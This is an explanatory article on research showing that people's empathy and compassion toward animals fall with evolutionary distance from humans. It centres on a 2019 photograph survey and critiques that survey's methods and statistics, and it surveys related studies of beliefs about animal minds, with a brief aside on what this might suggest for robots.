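# Human empathy toward animals and evolutionary distance, and what it suggests about robots

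## What empathy, compassion and evolutionary distance mean in these studies

On average, the longer ago a species shared a common ancestor with humans, the less people say they understand its feelings and the less they want to protect it. Asked to choose between photographs of a chimpanzee and an earthworm, people usually say they understand the chimpanzee better and would save it first. Humans last shared an ancestor with chimpanzees about 6.7 million years ago and with earthworms more than 600 million years ago.

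The empathy gradient is the average fall in people's empathy as species become more distantly related to humans. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) found this pattern in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, using an online survey in which people compared photographs of 52 species, mostly animals but also a few plants and a fungus. Earlier comparisons had mostly covered mammals and other vertebrates, and none that the three researchers knew of had compared people's answers with a dated family tree of life.

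Darwin wrote about how far sympathy reaches long before the survey. In *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), he called sympathy "beyond the confines of man" one of the latest moral acquisitions. He thought it arose almost by accident, as human sympathies grew more tender and spread more widely until they took in every sentient being. In his account, people cared for one another first and for animals later. He did not tie sympathy to kinship in that passage, and he limited it to beings that can feel.

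### Understanding, sharing, helping and believing

In everyday speech, people use "empathy" for several responses that can occur without one another. A diner who notices a lobster in a crowded restaurant tank may form an idea of what the lobster is going through, feel hemmed in herself, or want to get it out. Whether she believes a lobster can feel anything is separate from these responses.

Empathy is understanding another being's feelings, which psychologists call cognitive empathy, or sharing them, which they call affective empathy. Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with a motive to help. Attributed sentience is an observer's belief that a being can feel, whether or not the belief is true. A person can hold this belief without cognitive empathy, for example by being sure that an octopus feels pain but having no notion of what its life is like. A person can also have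 cognitive empathy without the belief, as when a filmgoer follows the feelings of a cartoon deer while knowing that a drawing feels nothing.

Piazza, Leach and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Animal Minds and Mirroring Their Emotions*, tested whether understanding an animal's feelings is separate from sharing them. The most popular questionnaire on the subject, from 2000, mixed the two with other reactions, such as distress at animals in pain, irritation at dogs that jump up, and readiness to help a lost puppy. Half of its 22 items mentioned pets, dogs or cats. Piazza and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 28 situations involving many kinds of animal. One version made a claim about what the animal feels (rats stuck in glue traps feel terror). The other described the respondent mirroring the animal (the thought of a coyote with its paw in a steel trap brings pain to one's own hand).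 They then kept the 22 statements that best separated the two tendencies.

A first sample of 150 people in Britain, many of them students, averaged 6.2 on the understanding items and 4.1 on the sharing items, on a scale of agreement from 1 to 7. The two scores correlated at only .34, so one accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. A second sample of 301 adults in the UK gave nearly the same averages and a correlation of .44. People in both samples readily agreed that animals have feelings in situations like these, but were less inclined to say that they felt something similar themselves.

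Part of that two-point gap probably comes from the wording, since it is much easier to agree that a caged hen is distressed than to report a phantom pain in the hand. The understanding items also depend heavily on belief. Someone who agrees that flies likely suffer when sprayed with poison has attributed sentience to flies, but may understand nothing else about them. As one would expect, scores on these items rose with scores on a separate measure of belief in animal minds (a correlation of .46). That measure was short and not very reliable, so the true correlation may be higher.

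The distinction is still useful because the two tendencies are linked to different behaviour. In the first sample, people who shared animals' feelings more ate less beef, pork and chicken. People who scored high on understanding also ate less beef and pork, but the link did not hold for chicken. Understanding better predicted how many of 32 animals a person felt any moral obligation towards, although Piazza and colleagues had expected sharing to be the better predictor.

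Miralles and colleagues asked each participant one of two questions. About half completed the sentence "I feel like I'm better able to understand the feelings or the emotions of" by clicking on one of two photographs. The rest imagined that the two individuals pictured were in danger of death and clicked on the one whose life they would spare first. The researchers took the first question to measure empathy and the second to measure compassion.

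The empathy question is about whether participants feel able to understand an organism, so it concerns cognitive empathy. A participant who picks the gorilla need not share its feelings, and nobody checked whether participants read the animals correctly. The question is also comparative, so someone shown an oak and a fungus must choose one even if she thinks neither has feelings. A low result for a species therefore means that people seldom chose it over the alternatives, not necessarily that they feel nothing for it.

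The compassion question raises a different difficulty because saving one individual means giving up the other. Several participants told the researchers that some of the choices made them uncomfortable. Miralles and colleagues interpret the answers as a mixture of how much a death would affect the participant and which of the two beings deserves to live. The empathy and compassion answers differ most clearly for the oak, which people chose to spare much more often than their claims to understand it would predict.

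### Common ancestors, clades and divergence time

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a single ancestral population, their most recent common ancestor, which lived 6.7 million years ago. The time since then is the two species' divergence time. Neither species descends from the other, and both have kept changing since they split.

A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Mammals are a clade, and primates are a smaller clade within it. All members of a clade that excludes humans have the same divergence time from humans, because the human line split from the whole group at one point. For example, snails, cuttlefish, earthworms, spiders and ticks all belong to the protostomes, a clade of invertebrates, so they are all at the same evolutionary distance from us. On this basis, the 51 non-human species in the survey fall into 24 clades. The nearest is the chimpanzee's, at 6.7 million years,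 and the farthest is the plants, at 1,496 million years. Miralles and colleagues left out microscopic life because human senses can't detect it.

Familiar mammals are near the close end of that range. *The genome of the naturally evolved obesity-prone Ossabaw miniature pig* uses calibration dates of roughly 85 to 97 million years ago for the split between humans and mice, 91 to 101 million for humans and dogs, and 151 to 166 million for humans and opossums. By these dates, dogs are no more closely related to us than mice are.

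All three ranges come from TimeTree, the public database that also supplied the dates for the survey. To estimate each date, geneticists line up the same genes from many species, count the differences that have built up since the lineages split, and convert the count into years using calibration points, often fossils of known age. Different teams choose different genes, fossils and statistical methods, so they get different dates for the same split. Kumar (2025), in *Enabling data-driven discoveries in evolutionary genetics and genomics*, recalls that he and S. Blair Hedges started TimeTree to gather these results in one place. It opened with 70 studies and now draws on more than 4,000.

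Kumar, Suleski and colleagues (2022), in *TimeTree 5*, describe how many published dates become one. Staff collect dated trees from the literature, match the species names to a standard list and merge the trees into a single global one. When a user enters two species, the software finds their most recent common ancestor and the two clades that descend from it. It then takes dates only from studies whose own trees also keep those two clades apart, and reports the median, so that one eccentric estimate cannot drag the result far. (The website's current account, in TimeTree's *Frequently Asked Questions*, names a different robust average, chosen for the same reason.)

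The reliability of a figure produced this way depends heavily on the split. The split between humans and chimpanzees is the most studied in the database, with 81 studies, yet estimates of its date still differ. BioNumbers' *Estimated time range of diversification of humans and chimpanzees* lists a textbook value of about 6 million years alongside a range of 5.6 to 8.3 million years, which was assumed in a paper on the Neanderthal genome for the average divergence of the DNA. But that range spans only 2.7 million years, which is barely visible on an axis almost 1,500 million years long.

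Most other splits have had far less scrutiny. According to Kumar and colleagues, the great majority of dates rest on a single study, and the number of splits falls roughly with the cube of the number of studies required, so doubling that requirement leaves about an eighth of the splits. TimeTree's maintainers strongly advise researchers to check the individual studies before relying on a date. Kumar also notes that molecular dates have often been older than the fossil record suggests, for example for the main groups of mammals and birds. Such a shift would stretch the axis of evolutionary distance without changing which species are closer to us, and a claim about a gradient depends mostly on that order. The exact position of any bend in the curve is much more sensitive to errors in the dates.

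### Relatedness is not resemblance

The survey participants had only photographs to judge from, so a species' evolutionary distance from humans could influence their choices only through what the pictures showed and what they already knew or believed about the species. Perceived similarity is how humanlike a being looks or acts to an observer, which can differ from how closely it is related to humans.

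The coelacanth, the standard example and one that Miralles and colleagues also use, looks more like a trout than a human but is more closely related to humans. It is a large deep-water fish with scales, fins and a tail. An early split among the bony fishes separated the ray-finned fishes, which include the trout, from the lobe-finned fishes. The lobe-finned line later divided again, and three branches survive: the coelacanths, the lungfishes, and the four-limbed land vertebrates, including humans. A coelacanth therefore shares a more recent common ancestor with a human than with a trout, and the trout is equally distant from both.

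*Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates* (Meyer, Schloissnig and colleagues, 2021) compared 697 genes across ten vertebrates and found that lungfishes are the closest living relatives of land vertebrates, with a common ancestor about 420 million years ago. The Sanger Institute's *Coelacanth genome surfaces* (2013) presents a tree based on 251 genes that also places the lungfish closer to land vertebrates than the coelacanth is. Anatomists had seen signs of the kinship between these fish and land vertebrates in the skeleton. In WHYY's *Coelacanth DNA analysis illuminates a time when fish crawled*, the palaeontologist Neil Shubin points out that the coelacanth has a humerus, the upper arm bone in humans, inside its fin.

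The coelacanth looks like a trout because both kept the general build of their early fish ancestors, while our own branch evolved a different body for life on land. Resemblance depends on how much two lineages have changed as well as how long ago they split. Appearance can be a poor guide to relatedness for a whole group. Tunicates, which include sea squirts, are more closely related to us than any insect is, but their bodies have changed so much that people reported about as little empathy for them as for organisms with no head or tail.

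Across the tree of life, species more closely related to us tend to look more like us. A species that split from our line recently has had less time to lose the traits we both inherited, so it usually keeps more of them, such as hands or a face with two forward-looking eyes. Miralles and colleagues therefore use divergence time as a rough stand-in for the number of visible traits a species shares with humans, and they suspect that people respond to those traits. If they are right, empathy should decrease as divergence time increases. That correlation can't show by itself that visible likeness causes the empathy, because close relatives also tend to behave more like us, and we tend to believe their minds are more like ours.

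The decline in human empathy with evolutionary distance comes up in discussions of robots because, if care depends on likeness, beings with very different bodies might care little for each other. That could apply to a robot's concern for humans as well as to human concern for robots. A robot shares no ancestor with us and so has no divergence time, so any lesson from the animal studies has to rest on resemblance or on beliefs about minds. Those studies also measured only how humans respond to animals, not how animals respond to humans.

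## How the decline in empathy was measured

For about a decade before the 2019 survey, psychologists compared people's responses to a few animal groups at a time. In *Empathy-related responses to moving film stimuli*, Westbury and Neumann (2008) showed 73 people film clips of humans, primates, four-legged mammals and birds in distress. The viewers rated their empathy, and sensors recorded their skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly. Both measures tended to be higher the closer the victim's group was to humans.

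Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, is a useful check on viewers' ratings because they can't easily adjust it. Someone who thinks she ought to care more about a chimpanzee than about a pigeon can simply rate the chimpanzee higher. But people also sweat from alarm or disgust, so a stronger response to an injured primate need not mean more empathy. Films of primates and birds also differ in much besides the species, such as the sounds and the kind of injury.

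People attribute mental states to animals far more often than to any other non-human target, according to Urquiza Haas and Kotrschal (2015). Harrison and Hall (2010), in *Anthropomorphism, empathy, and perceived communicative ability vary with phylogenetic relatedness to humans*, found that people saw more human traits in animals more closely related to humans, had more empathy for them, and thought they could communicate with them better. Because these three responses vary together, it's hard to tell which of them drives the others. For example, a zoo visitor may feel that she understands a gorilla's feelings because she thinks she can read its signals.

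*Inter-human and animal-directed empathy* (Prguda and Neumann, 2014) compared empathy for people with empathy for animals. Miralles and colleagues cite it as evidence that people respond more strongly to the classes of vertebrates closest to us, and that juvenile features in mammals can raise empathy. *Empathy-related ratings to still images of human and nonhuman animal groups in negative contexts graded for phylogenetic similarity* (Ingham, Neumann and Waters, 2015) used photographs instead of film and added reptiles. The ratings again broadly followed how closely each group is related to humans.

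Adding reptiles increased the variety of body forms shown but not the range of evolutionary distances, because birds and reptiles belong to a single clade. A lizard and a blackbird are equally distant from us, so if people feel more for the blackbird, divergence time can't explain the difference.

Brain scans match the ratings less closely. In *Neural responses to perceiving suffering in humans and animals*, Franklin and colleagues (2013) scanned people as they looked at pictures of suffering humans and dogs. Large areas of the brain responded to both, including the anterior cingulate gyrus, which earlier research had linked to empathy for others' suffering. Human suffering produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area associated with thinking about other people's minds, while dog suffering produced more in parietal and inferior frontal areas. The ratings place humans above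 four-legged mammals on a single scale, but the scans show two largely overlapping responses that differ partly in kind. The scans don't flatly contradict the ratings, because nobody knows how to convert brain activity into an amount of empathy. Dogs are also a poor stand-in for mammals in general, because so many people live with one.

*Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (2025), a review of the field, describes heart-rate variability, skin conductance and pupil size as reliable signs of a reaction to animal distress. It reports that these responses often grow with an animal's relatedness and perceived similarity to humans. In the eye-tracking experiments it covers, people look longest at mammals' faces, especially the eyes, and at their injuries. They give reptiles and invertebrates shorter or more scattered glances. Some of the difference in bodily response may therefore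 result from where people look.

All of these comparisons stayed within or close to the vertebrates. Four or five groups are enough to rank animals, but not to show whether empathy falls steadily, how fast it falls, or whether it ever levels off.

### Fifty-two species in random pairs

Miralles and colleagues wanted to plot a curve, so they needed species at many different distances from humans. Their 52 species were 46 non-human animals, humans, four plants and one fungus. Of the 24 non-human clades, 11 are small, and most of those are very closely related to humans. The researchers chose one species from each small clade and several from each larger one, up to eight for the protostomes (a snail, a cuttlefish, a scallop, an earthworm, a beetle, a shrimp, a spider and a tick). Any two species from the same clade had been evolving separately for at least 45 million years. The spread of scores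 within a clade therefore gives some idea of how much people's responses vary among species at the same distance from humans.

The researchers left out domestic species because breeders may have shaped them to suit human tastes and feelings. They also avoided animals that appear often in films and other media where possible, and used a beluga whale instead of a bottlenose dolphin. They used 208 photographs, four of each species, each showing a different individual. They chose only adults because of the earlier findings about young mammals. The four humans were two women and two men of different ethnic appearance.

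These precautions make sense for testing the effect of evolutionary distance, but they also remove several of the most likely exceptions. The curve covers wild adult animals that few people know from cartoons, so it doesn't directly show how people feel about puppies or pet cats.

Each participant answered either the empathy question or the compassion question for 22 random pairs. The two species in a pair came from different clades, and no species appeared twice, so each participant saw 44 of the 52 species. The website gave no names or other information about the individuals. At the end, it showed three of the earlier pairs again to check whether participants gave the same answers.

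Between November and December 2018, 3,509 people took part. Miralles and colleagues removed anyone who had no European nationality, was under 18, had missing data, or changed more than one of the three repeated answers. They also discarded individual answers that took less than a fifth of a second or more than seven minutes. That left 2,347 people, with 1,134 for the empathy question and 1,213 for the compassion question. About 61 per cent of the 2,347 were women.

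The check on repeated answers is fairly weak. Somebody clicking at random would match at least two of the three earlier answers, and so stay in the sample, half the time. Random clicks push every species towards a score of one half, which would make the differences between species look smaller than they are. The check would also make differences look larger, because people with no preference between a mushroom and a sea anemone were more likely to change their answers, and so drop out, than people with firm preferences.

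### The scores and the curves

A species' empathy score is the share of its pairings in which people chose it as the one whose feelings they could better understand. Its compassion score is the share in which they chose to spare it. A score of 0.91 means that people chose the species in 91% of its pairings.

| | Empathy | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | 0.12 to 0.91 | 0.08 to 0.79 |
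| Fall over the first 100 million years, from the fitted curve | about 11 points | about 7 points |
| Estimated start of the plateau, in millions of years | 611 | 565 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that start | 518 to 703 | 413 to 797 |

The empathy scores come from about 25,000 choices, so each species appeared roughly 960 times. With that many appearances, chance alone would rarely move a score by more than three percentage points. A gap of ten or twenty points between two species at the same distance from humans therefore reflects a real difference in how people responded to them.

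Across the 52 species, the two scores had a correlation of 0.868, so either one accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other. The tick, the oak and the great white shark are the clearest exceptions. Different people answered the two questions, so the correlation doesn't show that the participants who best understood animals were also the keenest to save them.

Miralles and colleagues described the fall in scores with a quadratic curve. For empathy, if *t* is the divergence time in millions of years, the curve is

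score = starting value − 0.0012 × *t* + 0.00000053 × *t*²

The middle term lowers the score at a constant rate. The last term raises it by an amount that grows with the square of the time, gradually offsetting the fall. Over the first 100 million years, the middle term subtracts 12 points and the last term adds about half a point, for a net fall of a little over 11 points on a scale of 100. By about 566 million years, the curve is falling half as fast as at the start. It reaches its lowest point at about 1,130 million years and then rises.

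A quadratic curve that falls more and more slowly must eventually turn upwards, whatever the data beyond that point look like, so the rise at the end needn't mean that people feel closer to a rose than to a mushroom. For compassion, the corresponding terms are −0.00078 and 0.00000039, which give a shallower fall and a lowest point at about 1,000 million years. The difference between the initial slopes was statistically significant, but the difference in how sharply the curves bend was not. Miralles and colleagues also see no sudden break at the boundaries people often draw in ethics, such as the one between humans and other animals.

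To find where the decline stops, the researchers fitted a different shape to the scores, made of two straight lines that meet at a bend. A computer tried many combinations of the bend's position, the slope on each side and the starting value, and kept the one that came closest to the scores. The researchers then repeated the fit on at least 5,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the bend's position varied.

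For empathy, the bend came at 611 million years, with a confidence interval of 518 to 703. Beyond it is the plateau, where scores no longer fall as divergence time increases. The lamprey, a jawless fish whose line split from ours 615 million years ago, falls almost exactly at the bend, so the curve seems to level off where the jawed vertebrates end. Miralles and colleagues call the estimate imprecise and suggest that the real change might come at a greater divergence time, among organisms without a head or a tail end, such as jellyfish, fungi and plants. In their sample, those organisms start at 824 million years, well outside the confidence interval. The researchers explain this by saying that sea urchins, tunicates and scallops, which are closer to us but have bodies that are hard to read, scored so low that they shifted the bend towards the present. That is plausible, though they proposed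 it after seeing the curve.

They also list compassion's earlier bend, at 565 million years, as a difference between the two responses. The intervals give little support for this, because the interval for compassion, 413 to 797 million years, contains the whole interval for empathy. The two plateaus could easily begin at the same point.

When the two species were equally distant from humans, participants took an average of about 6.5 seconds to answer one question and 8 seconds to answer the other. The paper's results section lists the longer time for empathy, but this looks like a slip. According to the discussion, people hesitated longer over whom to save, and a later analysis of the empathy answers gives 6.6 seconds. For both questions, people answered about 0.17 seconds faster for every additional 100 million years of difference between the two species' evolutionary distances from humans.

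### How often a chimpanzee beats a plant

The scores average over many opponents. To estimate the odds in a single pair, Miralles and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. It works with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of 2.54 means odds of about 12.7 to 1, or a 93 per cent chance.

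The model takes the difference between the two species' divergence times, multiplies it by a fitted number and converts the result into a probability:

probability of choosing the closer species = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × *D*))

Here *D* is the difference in divergence time and *b* is the fitted effect. The published values of *b* are 2.54 for empathy and 0.63 for compassion, both for a difference of "one million year".

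That unit can't be right. If every million years added 2.54 to the logit, a species two million years closer to humans than its rival would win about 99.4 per cent of the time, and one ten million years closer would have odds of more than 100 billion to 1. People would almost never choose a gorilla over a chimpanzee, and scores would run nearly all the way from 0 to 1. But the gorilla scored slightly higher than the chimpanzee, and rockweed, the seaweed that ranked lowest for empathy, won 12 per cent of its comparisons.

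The coefficients are much easier to interpret per billion years of divergence time. The divergence times of chimpanzees (6.7 million years) and plants (1,496 million years) differ by about 1.489 billion years. For empathy, multiplying this difference by the coefficient of 2.54 gives a logit of 3.78, or odds of about 44 to 1, so people would choose the chimpanzee over the plant about 98 per cent of the time. For compassion, the coefficient of 0.63 gives a logit of 0.94, so people would spare the chimpanzee about 72 per cent of the time. Based on the standard errors, these percentages could range from roughly 96 to 99 per cent for empathy and 64 to 79 per cent for compassion.

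The billion-year unit is an inference from the scores. The 2019 paper never states it, and *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings* (Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond, 2022) repeats both the 2.54 and the unit of one million years. Other scales are possible. The 2019 paper gives the difference between the empathy and compassion slopes as 0.156, but subtracting one published slope from the other gives only 0.00042. For that comparison, at least, the researchers must have measured time in units of about 370 million years.

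If the 2.54 used the same unit, 370 million years, people would choose the chimpanzee over a plant more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Rockweed would also have been chosen in hardly any of its pairs. But it scored 12 per cent, entirely from being chosen over animals and the mushroom, since pairs always came from different clades and it never faced another plant. A unit of a billion years is therefore the better guess, although no single straight slope will match every score when the real relationship is curved.

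The percentages also apply to only one kind of participant. Miralles and colleagues let the effect of distance vary with each person's sex, age, diet, pets, knowledge of biodiversity, and opinions on hunting and the value of animal life, and in a model like this the main number is the slope for the baseline participant. Judging by the categories the researchers plotted against the baseline, she is an omnivorous woman of average age who knows little about biodiversity, has no strong view on hunting and values animal and human lives equally. Diet made a significant difference to the compassion answers but not the empathy answers, so the contrast between 98 and 72 per cent would be different for a vegetarian.

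### What a relative score can hide

Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average score must be close to one half however much people care about the species shown. If the survey had included only invertebrates, some of them would still have scored well above one half. If people became twice as compassionate towards every species, the scores might not change.

This makes the plateau hard to interpret. Suppose that 13 of the 52 species aroused no empathy. Each would lose to any of the other 39, and when two of the 13 met, people would have to guess. Setting aside the rule about clades, each of the 13 would meet another of the 13 in about 12 of every 51 comparisons and win half of those, for a score of about 0.12, which is also the lowest empathy score in the survey. The method would therefore produce a low, flat stretch whether people had no empathy for the most distant organisms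 or a small, roughly equal amount for each. Miralles and colleagues interpret the low level as the most basic signal, the recognition that something is alive, but the scores are also consistent with no empathy.

The method can also exaggerate small differences. If everybody found a gibbon very slightly easier to understand than a hare, everybody would choose the gibbon. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, says that the compassion people feel for different species might vary by several orders of magnitude, which the compassion question can't measure because it forces a choice. The commentary suggests asking how many animals of one species are worth as much as one of another, or how much people would pay to save them. Either question would measure the size of the differences as well as the ranking, though people may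 find it very hard to answer consistently.

Asking people to choose between species may change how they respond. Discover Magazine's *The Complex Ways Humans Empathize With Other Animals* describes experiments by the psychologist Daryl Cameron and colleagues with humans and koalas. When people had to choose between empathizing with a human and with a koala, they tended to pick the human. The researchers then presented each one separately and asked people whether they would rather respond with empathy or stay objective. Most preferred to stay objective about the human, but they were more likely to choose empathy for the koala. Which species people favor in a forced choice therefore doesn't show how willing they are to empathize with either one alone, and the compassion question forces a particularly stark choice.

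### Fewer distances than species

The survey had 52 species but only 25 different distances from humans, including zero for humans. Eight protostomes share one divergence date and four plants share another. Miralles and colleagues treated the 52 scores as independent evidence when they fitted their curves. But a beetle and a spider both inherited a hard outer skeleton and jointed legs from a common ancestor. If people dislike jointed legs, both animals will score low, and that is closer to one piece of evidence about distance than to two.

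The reported probability of the quadratic fit for empathy arising by chance is less than one in ten million billion. This figure overstates the evidence, because the species share much of their ancestry and so are not independent data points. The decline would very probably remain in a stricter analysis, since empathy falls from primates to other mammals, then to other vertebrates, and then to invertebrates. The location of the bend in the curve is less certain, because it depends on a few clades that diverged from humans around 600 million years ago.

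The far end of the curve also has few data points. Four plants and a mushroom are the only organisms beyond the jellyfish and anemones at 824 million years, though that range makes up about 45 per cent of the time axis. Most people probably doubt that plants and fungi have feelings to understand, so this part of the plateau may reflect that doubt more than a response to evolutionary distance.

The photographs add uncertainty too. With four per species, one appealing photograph of a bear or one badly lit photograph of a lizard could noticeably change a score. The statistical model allowed for differences between species and between participants, but not separately for differences between photographs. The Effective Altruism Forum commentary questions whether four pictures represent a species well enough. It also adds neuron count to the traits that probably vary with evolutionary distance and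 might affect people's choices.

### Who answered

The participants were volunteers who found the survey online, and its first page told them that it was about how people perceive other forms of life. People who choose to take such a survey may well care or know more about animals than their neighbours do. The fall in empathy scores varied with participants' sex, age, knowledge of biodiversity, and opinions of hunting and the value of animal life. The fall in compassion scores varied with the same factors except sex, and also with diet and the number of kinds of pet participants had. According to Miralles and colleagues, empathy scores stayed strongly correlated with divergence time despite such differences. This is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on who answered, but it applies only to the kinds of people who took part.

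All the participants were European, because the researchers had excluded everyone else to reduce cultural differences. The researchers say the result needs testing with people outside the West, such as hunter-gatherers and herders. Both groups deal with animals daily, as prey or livestock, and might well claim to understand an antelope or a goat better than an ape they have never seen. A later repeat with autistic adults again used French-speaking Europeans, and Dollion and co-authors (2025) extended the question to children. Neither study tested the result outside the West, so the gradient is so far a finding about European adults.

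### Why orangutans scored above humans

The orangutan had the highest empathy score, at 0.91, followed by the gorilla at 0.89, humans at 0.87 and the chimpanzee at 0.86. If empathy simply followed evolutionary distance, humans would have come first, because their distance is zero. The difference between humans and orangutans was statistically significant, but those between humans and the other two apes were not. Miralles and colleagues give these figures in their 2022 paper, which reuses the empathy answers from 2019 as a comparison group. In the discussion, they rank humans fourth, behind all three apes, although the chimpanzee's score is lower than the human one.

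The score averages over every organism a species was paired with, from gorillas to seaweed, so an orangutan can score higher than a human overall even if most people say they understand the human better when they see the two together. When a pair contained a human and another primate, about 69 per cent of the comparison group chose the human. With about 25,000 choices spread over more than 1,200 possible pairings, only around 20 people would have seen any particular one, and the significance test left out pairs of humans and orangutans.

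The gap between humans and orangutans is also fragile. The researchers calculate that removing just 12 participants who preferred the non-human species would make it non-significant. They also compared humans with whichever species scored highest, and the highest of 52 scores is usually partly due to chance. But chance doesn't explain why humans didn't score clearly highest. For humans to score significantly higher than chimpanzees, the researchers would have had to remove at least 49 participants who preferred the non-human species.

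The researchers suggest that a few autistic people in the comparison group may have lowered the human score a little, since autistic adults chose humans much less often, but they think this explains only part of the result. The four photographs of people may also have affected the score, though the researchers could not assess their influence. Participants' answers may also have reflected what they really thought. People hide and fake their feelings, and a stranger's face can be hard to read without context, whereas an orangutan cannot tell people that they have misread it.

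## Which animals people believe can feel and think

Participants in the photograph survey who didn't choose the tick may have thought its feelings were too foreign to understand, or that it had none. Miralles and colleagues didn't ask which. Other researchers have asked people directly what animals can feel and think, and found that belief in animal minds also tends to weaken with evolutionary distance from humans.

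In *Evaluation of Animal "Intelligence" by University Students* (Nakajima, 1992), 117 students rated the intelligence of 60 kinds of animal on a 100-point scale. The ratings mostly rose along the traditional ranking from amoeba to chimpanzee, but the students put the Japanese monkey above the orangutan and the gorilla, and rated dogs and dolphins as highly as primates. They also rated birds that mimic sounds above other birds, and social insects above other insects. Apes are more closely related to us than monkeys are, so familiarity or reputation probably influenced the students as well as kinship.

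Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal review several later studies with similar results. Eddy, Gallup and Povinelli (1993) asked people which animals can recognise themselves, understand another's intentions or deceive. Herzog and Galvin (1997) asked about a range of capacities, including higher thought, and Nakajima, Arimitsu and Lattal (2002) compared how students in Japan and the United States viewed animal intelligence. In each study, people attributed more of these abilities to animals that were more closely related to humans and seemed more like us.

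### Ratings of 36 wild animals

For *Into the Animal Mind*, Callahan, Satterfield and Zhao (2021) paid 2,342 Americans 25 cents each to take an online survey about wild animals. Each participant rated one species, picked at random from 36, on 40 capabilities from 0 (not at all capable) to 10 (extremely capable). The researchers found two clusters of capabilities that people tended to rate similarly, and called them cognitive and emotive traits. Half of the capabilities fitted neither cluster.

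| Group | Cognitive traits (such as problem-solving, long-term memory, cooperation) | Emotive traits (such as guilt, grief, imagination) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Birds | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Invertebrates | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Reptiles | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Amphibians | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Fish | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Participants here didn't have to choose between animals, so forced choice doesn't explain the decline, though it might partly explain the one in the photograph survey. The animal's group accounted for a little over a fifth of the variation in scores. The participants' sex, age, knowledge of wildlife, zoo visits and membership of conservation organisations together accounted for less than 4 per cent. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and some people gave a fish higher scores than others gave a mammal.

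The order in the table differs from the order of divergence times in two places. Birds scored almost two points higher than reptiles on cognitive traits, although both are equally distant from us. Invertebrates are more distant from us than any vertebrate, yet they scored higher than reptiles, amphibians and fish on cognitive traits, while tying with fish for last on emotive ones. Three of the six invertebrates, a honey bee, an ant and a wasp, live in colonies, and the cognitive items included cooperating and helping one's own kind, which these insects visibly do. Another was the octopus, whose intelligence has become a popular subject in books and newspapers.

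*A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* (Yakhlef, Magalhães-Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2025) shows differences within animal groups more clearly. In the survey, 87 people who work in wildlife conservation rated 15 species from 1 (no consciousness) to 7 (consciousness comparable to that of humans). The chimpanzee averaged 6.6, the elephant and the dolphin 6.2, the raven 5.7, the wolf and the octopus 5.5, and the rat 4.9. The house sparrow averaged 4.1, the python and the honeybee 3.3, the salmon 3.2, the tree frog 3.1, the cockroach 2.3 and the housefly 2.2.

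Ravens and sparrows belong to the same order of birds, but the conservationists rated them 1.6 points apart, nearly as far apart as a rat and a salmon. Yakhlef and colleagues think that research and media coverage have given ravens a reputation for intelligence. They offer several reasons why the honeybee scored higher than the other insects, including its usefulness to humans and its looks. How conscious people think a species is doesn't depend only on its place on the family tree, and its reputation can make a large difference.

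### Pain is easier to believe in than guilt

People attribute simple mental states to many more animals than they do complex ones. Rasmussen and colleagues (1993), in *Humans' Perceptions of Animal Mentality*, asked 294 students whether a dog, a cat, a bird, a fish and a school-age child could perform or experience 12 common mental operations. The answers fell into two levels, "simple thinking", which included emotion and play, and "complex thinking", which included counting and foresight. Students ascribed simple thinking to animals more readily than complex thinking. A survey in Burghardt's *Animal Awareness* (1985) also found that lay people considered emotional continuity between humans and animals more likely than intellectual continuity.

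Similarly, according to Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal, people ascribe fear, joy and anger to more kinds of animals than they do shame, pride or jealousy. In their view, this is because we can picture a frightened or angry creature, but not memory or foresight.

Faunalytics' *Not All Companion Animals Are Seen As Equal* summarises a survey of beliefs about pets' mental capacities. People rated mammals highest overall and arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs) lowest, but in every class of animal they rated the capacity to suffer above intelligence, memory, learning and attachment. People who doubted that a pet could bond with its owner were still fairly willing to believe that it could suffer.

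In the American survey of 36 wild animals, participants rated every species higher on cognitive than on emotive traits. That appears to contradict all this, but the survey compared demanding feelings with fairly undemanding thoughts. Callahan and colleagues generally avoided basic emotions such as fear and anger, so their emotive list consists of guilt, shame, remorse, the appreciation of art and similar items. Their cognitive list includes learning by trial and error, which is much easier to imagine in a lizard than remorse is. They conclude that the public doesn't over-ascribe feelings to animals relative to thought, but a participant who gave a wolf a low score for remorse may have had no doubt that wolves feel pain.

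Between mammals and fish, the cognitive score falls by nearly half (3.2 points) and the emotive score by two thirds (2.9 points). The emotive score falls by a larger share because it starts much lower. Belief that animals feel pain probably declines more slowly than either score, since the other surveys show that people widely attribute pain to animals, but this is a guess.

A person can think a chicken is stupid and still think it suffers, so ratings of an animal's intelligence are a poor substitute for ratings of its sentience when predicting people's concern for it.

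### What animal-behaviour researchers believe

*Animal emotions and consciousness* (Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 100 animal-behaviour researchers, including 45 graduate students and 31 faculty. The researchers said how many members of each animal group have emotions that shape their behaviour, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For non-human primates, 98 per cent answered "most" or "all or nearly all", with an average confidence of 4.5.

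| Group | Ascribed emotions to most or all members | The same, among confident respondents only | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other mammals | 89% | 96% | 4.2 |
| Birds | 78% | 95% | 3.7 |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 72% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Fish | 53% | 81% | 2.9 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | 85% | 2.8 |
| Insects | 25% | 45% | 2.5 |
| Other invertebrates | 21% | 38% | 2.4 |

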